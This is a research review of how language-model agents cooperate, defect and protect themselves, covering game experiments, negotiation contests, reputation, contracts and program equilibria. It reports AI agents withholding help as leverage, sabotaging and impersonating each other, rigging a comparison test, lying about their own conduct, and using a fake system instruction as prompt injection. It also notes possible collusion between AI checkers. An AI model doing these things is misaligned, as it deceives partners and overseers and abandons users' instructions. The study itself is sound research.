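| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The three OpenAI models could do the task when others helped them, so their main failure was in giving help. But the results don't perfectly separate failures to help from failures to do the task. Automating the requests should not have made o3-mini do worse, but it did, even though o3-mini answered 95 per cent of the requests it received in the ordinary game. Receiving many more requests may have changed how it behaved.

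The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for o3, which planned to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39 per cent of the private notes it wrote before acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Conditional cooperation makes sense when a partner might exploit a favour, but o3 applied it in a game that had no trading, where it had nothing to protect and nobody gained by holding out.

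Paying senders $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a task was worth, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Explicitly telling the agents to ask for what they needed, send what others requested and submit when ready raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Hiding the other agents' earnings raised o3-mini's output by 29 per cent but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent. The increase suggests that o3-mini had been treating the game as a competition. All these models date from 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones.

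### How agents respond to reliable cooperators

If agents defect because they expect others to, adding reliable cooperators should make them defect less. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested this with groups of five copies of a small open model. Every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, then played again in later episodes without knowing who was who. In some groups, only two of the five had instructions to cooperate by default, treat an occasional defection as a mistake, and retaliate only mildly and briefly.

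Compared with groups that had no designated cooperators, the uninstructed agents' cooperation rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, 12 for a small DeepSeek model and 1 for Olmo 3 7B, but fell by 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because the three models that cooperated more are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other two are not. This explanation is tentative, since the comparison covers only five models and one of them barely changed.

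Jung and colleagues also had each model play 30 rounds against extortioners of the kind Press and Dyson described, and against generous strategies. An agent that judges its partners well should cooperate much more with the generous ones. Qwen cooperated 53 percentage points more with them, while Gemma cooperated about equally with both. Llama cooperated 12 points more with the extortioners, so it was both open to exploitation and too guarded with generous partners.

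Qwen's reasoning shows how it ended up defecting needlessly. It assumed that its partner would cooperate with some fixed probability p, and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1. This calculation is right for a single round, but it ignores how defecting affects what the partner does next.

A one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score largely corrected this in Qwen. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous partners and with extortioners grew from 53 to 80 points. It kept cooperating with the generous partners, while its cooperation with the extortioners still collapsed. This is better evidence than the retraining of Mistral, because it shows a model becoming more cooperative with good partners without becoming easier to exploit. The reminder did not help Llama.

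### Three agents that took each other for saboteurs

Agents may also see hostility where there is only a conflict between their instructions. In another of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different language. Each found that something kept undoing its work, and none knew at first that the others existed.

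All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's script would leave it alone.

The agents in this experiment began to sabotage each other, although none had been a saboteur before. An agent that considers only how likely a saboteur would be to interfere with its work will treat interference as strong evidence of sabotage. It also has to consider how likely a colleague with different orders would be to do the same. Here such a colleague was almost certain to interfere, which made interference weak evidence of sabotage.

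Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. The agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, removed their hostile code, left notes of apology and asked a human to decide. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Even the more capable models, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, sometimes took control by force before making peace.

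The agents' users wouldn't always want a truce either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. The experiment also had no real saboteur, so the 98 per cent figure doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit Mythos 5 by proposing a truce and then breaking it.

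### Ruthless negotiators and lost deals

In a negotiation, walking away from a deal that would have benefited both sides is the equivalent of mutual defection. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this through a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over matters including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and self-interest).

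Warm agents earned more overall, but only because they reached more deals. When a rental or job negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points from it than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach agreement. For example, an agent that takes 60 per cent of the gains in each deal but reaches a deal in 70 per cent of negotiations would average 42 per cent of the gains. An agent that takes 48 per cent and reaches a deal in 95 per cent of negotiations would average about 46 per cent.

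A GlobeNewswire (2026) announcement of the competition's publication in the journal PNAS describes an extreme case. An agent called The Art of the Deal was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away, so it gained little for itself. Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, did well at both reaching deals and gaining value for itself.

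These results show that harshness can hurt an agent when others are free to leave. They are weaker evidence that a warm agent is safe, because most entrants wrote one set of instructions for many opponents and did not train an agent to exploit a specific one. Inject+Voss, the closest thing to an attacker, sent its opponents a fake system instruction that got them to reveal their best offers, and it was among the agents that gained the most value for themselves. But its opponents were among the least satisfied, which lowered its overall ranking because the ranking counted satisfaction as well as gains.

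The competition has other limits. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each negotiation stood alone, so an agent could not punish a cheat later or build up trust. The people who wrote the instructions chose how warm to make them, so the warm agents' instructions may also have been better in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other treats it.

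### How to detect needless defection

A developer who adds a defence should test the agent before and after with the same set of partners, and record the results for each kind separately:

| Partner | What to measure | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable conditional cooperator** | How often the agent defects first | Needless defection |
| **Cooperator that defects once by mistake** | How many rounds pass before cooperation resumes | Too little forgiveness |
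| **Constant defector** | How far the agent falls below its security value | Too much trust |
| **Attacker trained against the defended agent** | The same, and the attacker's gain | A weakness that fixed partners don't reveal |

A partner that cooperates but sometimes defects by mistake is the easiest to leave out of the test and probably the most informative. Tit-for-tat does well with reliable cooperators and constant defectors, so only an accidental defection shows how long it can go on retaliating. The test should also use both short and long histories, because several models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated well when they could see 2 rounds and hardly at all when they could see 80.

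An agent that defects first may be greedy rather than cautious, since language models also break contracts with honest partners for profit. One way to separate the motives is to tell the agent, truthfully, that its partner has already cooperated and that this is the last round. The agent then has nothing to guard against, so if it still defects, greed is the more likely reason. In a game where helping doesn't reduce the agent's own payoff, like the one Yadav and colleagues built, greed is no reason to defect either. An agent that still withholds help is either treating the game as a contest or misunderstanding it.

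An average over all these partners would hide the problem, because the average depends on how many of each kind the developer included. In the trial-round example, an agent that retaliates after one defection has the lowest loss of the four when 90 per cent of its partners are defectors and the highest when 10 per cent are. If the developer reports results separately for each kind of partner, whoever deploys the agent can weight them by how often it is likely to meet each kind.

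## How much protection can reputation, contracts and shared programs give?

However well an agent judges its partners, it can still lose to a defector it has never met, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma no policy can cooperate without risking exploitation. Changing the setting can add protection that no policy provides alone. A market can publish its members' past behavior, a court can penalize defectors, and programs can read each other's code before they move. These protections work only if someone can observe the relevant behavior or code, or enforce the penalties.

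### Reputation

Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity because it responds to how a partner has treated it. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped others, so it can respond to what a stranger did before they met.

If a defector plays one round with each of 100 tit-for-tat players and the players share no information, it earns 5 points from each, or 500 in total, and they earn nothing. If the first victim warns the others, the defector earns 5 points once and 1 point from each of the other 99, or 104 in total. The players' combined loss, relative to their security values, falls from 100 points to 1.

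Reputation can protect cooperative agents only if someone sees what each agent does and reports it truthfully to that agent's future partners. The agent must also be unable to escape the report by changing its identity.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language-model agents could maintain such a system through gossip. In their main game, nine agents had 36 encounters. In each one, a donor could give up 1 point so that a recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, and each donor became a recipient in its next encounter. After each encounter, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent could read all earlier messages.

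The researchers told the agents to maximise their own long-term reward in a game with no fixed end. If everyone refuses to help a reported defector, a donor gives up 1 point now to keep the 5 points it can expect next time. Donating therefore pays when

γ · 5 ≥ 1,

where γ is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. The threshold is 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode behaved much as this predicts. It never donated when γ was 0.1, donated 80 per cent of the time at 0.5, and always donated at 0.99. GPT-4o Mini donated every time even at 0.1, when a selfish agent would have refused.

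The researchers then added a greedy agent that always defected and never posted a message. The reasoning models criticised it in 92 per cent of encounters, and agents cooperated with it much less than with each other. Zhu and colleagues report that the groups also resisted agents that colluded in their gossip, because critical messages gradually turned the others against persistent defectors.

### False reports

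In another version, donors could also publish unverified reports about their own behaviour. The table shows how often each model cooperated at a γ of 0.99.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
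| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Cooperation survived in five of the eight models and mostly collapsed in the other three. Nobody had told those three to lie. In one game, Qwen3 reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so it could defect and claim to have cooperated. The lies failed because the recipients could contradict them, and Qwen3's agents ended up with nothing.

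Recipients sometimes published false reports too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3 accused a cooperator of defecting. A false accusation can lead agents that believe it to defect against an honest partner. These agents have no earlier dealings with that partner to check the report against, but they can check whether the accuser has described their own behaviour accurately.

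Reputation can also help in simulated markets. Zhu and colleagues tested one where sellers could save money by supplying poor goods and buyers could publish reviews. With reviews, sellers run by DeepSeek's reasoning model supplied high-quality goods 99 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent without them, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Sellers run by GPT-4o Mini improved only from 0 to 13 per cent.

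### Bare records and new names

Reputation helped cooperation much less in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which mixed six models and showed each agent its partner's last three rounds. The average payoff was 32 per cent, on a scale where 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners reduced the average to 23 per cent.

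In theory, the extra records should help. Without them, an agent that refused to help a known cheat looks the same as one that cheated an honest partner, so punishing a cheat damages the punisher's reputation. But the models seem to have been unable to use the records well.

Several differences could explain why gossip worked better. Zhu and colleagues appear to have used only one model in each group, and their prompts warned agents that reports could affect how others treated them. The messages also expressed approval or disapproval. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent. Telling the agents what the numbers meant raised cooperation to 99 per cent.

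Tewolde and colleagues also found that models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had recently defected, so a defector has a strong reason to return under a new name.

Charging for new names would reduce this incentive. Under the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a cheat that uses a new name every round earns 5 points a round from trusting partners, while an honest agent earns 3. A fee of more than 2 points per name makes the cheat worse off than the honest agent, which pays only once. The fee doesn't stop an attacker that will pay any amount to do harm.

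### Contracts that change the payoffs

A binding contract can protect an agent from a partner it knows nothing about. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator 3 points. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. It also guarantees 3 points, so the security value rises from 1 to 3. A payment of just over 2 points would deter a selfish player, but a payment of 3 also fully compensates the victim.

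A purely harmful attacker would refuse to sign the contract. The agent can then defect and still get its original security value of 1, so it loses nothing by making the offer. An agent playing tit-for-tat, however, has to risk a point to find out whether a stranger will cooperate.

The contract needs someone who can identify defectors and make them pay. If a court detects only half of all defections, the payment must double to 6 points to have the same average effect, and the defector must have 6 points to pay. A court that sometimes blames the wrong player also gives players a reason to make false complaints. Without a court, the contract is only a promise, and the models in ContractSim often broke their promises.

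### Mediators that move for both players

A mediator is a third party that players can allow to move on their behalf. Its rule is public. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. The table shows what an agent earns.

| Agent's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates without delegating | Other defects without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
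| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate alone** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect alone** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points more when the other player delegates too. It also guarantees the security value of 1, even in a single round.

The mediator needs only a list of the players who have delegated and control over their moves. Where software can carry out those moves, the mediator is easier to run than a court because it doesn't have to detect defection or collect money. But an attacker who took it over could make every player that delegated cooperate with a defector. The rule also makes the mediator defect needlessly on an honest player who cooperates without delegating.

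### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms by testing six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, every agent proposed terms, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

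The table shows average payoffs on the same scale as before. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | – |
| **Repeated play with one partner** | 59% | 99% |
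| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Repeated play, mediators and contracts reward agents for cooperating with each other. With these mechanisms, competition made cooperation more common, because agents that did not cooperate gradually disappeared. Competition made cooperation rarer when there was no such mechanism.

Scores varied between models around these averages. GPT-4o scored only 24 per cent with a mediator, partly because it often failed to delegate and so lost the mediator's protection. In some cases it identified delegating as the best choice but chose at random in order to stay unpredictable.

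Contracts didn't make all the agents safe either. An agent that accepts bad terms can lose even when a court enforces them perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent, more than everyone gets from full cooperation, so the excess must come at others' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent, although this figure is very uncertain, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice".

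The experiment also included no agent trained to exploit the others. An attacker might learn to propose contracts with a hidden flaw, for example, and it is hard to tell from the results how often the models would notice the flaw.

### Programs that read each other

Players can also make their cooperation conditional without a third party if each can read the other's program before the game. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea, which Moshe Tennenholtz developed formally in 2004, to a 1988 paper by Howard.

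In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even if the game lasts a single round.

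A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself never loses to a defector, but it also defects on almost everyone else. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of it would defect on each other. Two copies that would otherwise cooperate will both defect if someone renames a single variable in one of them.

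*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposed a program that responds to what the other program does rather than to its code. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Eventually one of these runs cooperates immediately, and each earlier run copies that cooperation, so the two programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the simulated move taking the place of the previous round.

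Against a constant defector, the program sees a defection whenever it runs its opponent, so it defects with probability 1 − ε and earns 1 point. With probability ε it cooperates and earns 0. Its average payoff is

(1 − ε) · 1 + ε · 0 = 1 − ε.

The security value is 1, so the expected loss is ε times one point. If ε is 0.05, the program loses 0.05 points on average in a single round. Against a hundred defectors, or one defector under a hundred names, it would lose 5 points, while tit-for-tat would lose 100.

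No other opponent can push its average payoff lower, as long as the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the game. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q and earns an average of

1 − ε + 3q − (1 − ε)q².

Because q is at most 1, 3q is never smaller than (1 − ε)q², so the payoff is lowest when q is 0. A self-interested opponent does best by always cooperating if ε is below one third.

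Making ε smaller reduces the loss but takes more computation. Two copies need a chain of 20 runs on average when ε is 0.05, and 100 when it is 0.01. With three players, each run may start two more, so the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines when every chain stops.

The protection holds only if the program that a player shows is the one that actually plays, and if that program cannot tell when another program is simulating it. Otherwise, the player could appear to cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game.

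A third approach is to cooperate only after finding a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, which defectors can't exploit. Two copies of it cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate first.

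### Language models that read and write programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Nobody had written these strategies to mislead a reader, so a hostile program would probably be harder to judge.

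The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code, and after every ten-round match the agents could read that code and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where useful, and some only to maximise their payoff.

The other two groups exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Reading code may have done little to limit the exploitation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat. Ten rounds are enough for direct reciprocity to work, so the experiment is weak evidence about protection in a single round.

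In a simulation where more successful agents became more common, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. When the game was instead collecting coins on a grid, agents that only maximised their own payoff took over.

People have also found it hard to write programs that analyse other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code, but the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents safely instead.

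### Why model weights are harder to read

A reader can trace every branch of a short program and find the line that makes it defect. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "cooperate if the other player cooperates". Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

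Oesterheld's method avoids this problem because it only needs to run the other program. But with language models, a chain of 20 runs would take 20 calls to a large model. Each simulation would also need the same instructions and conversation history the model has in the real game, since small changes in a prompt can change whether a model cooperates.

Sharing weights also helps attackers, who can train against a frozen copy in private and speed up that training by looking inside the network.

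Partial access may be enough for some purposes. Duclaux and colleagues model players who only partly know each other's programs, for example because they can send a model questions but can't read its weights. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They warn that AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

The model can also write a short program that makes the binding moves, as Kimi K2's agents did. The other side then only has to understand the program, provided the model can't override it.
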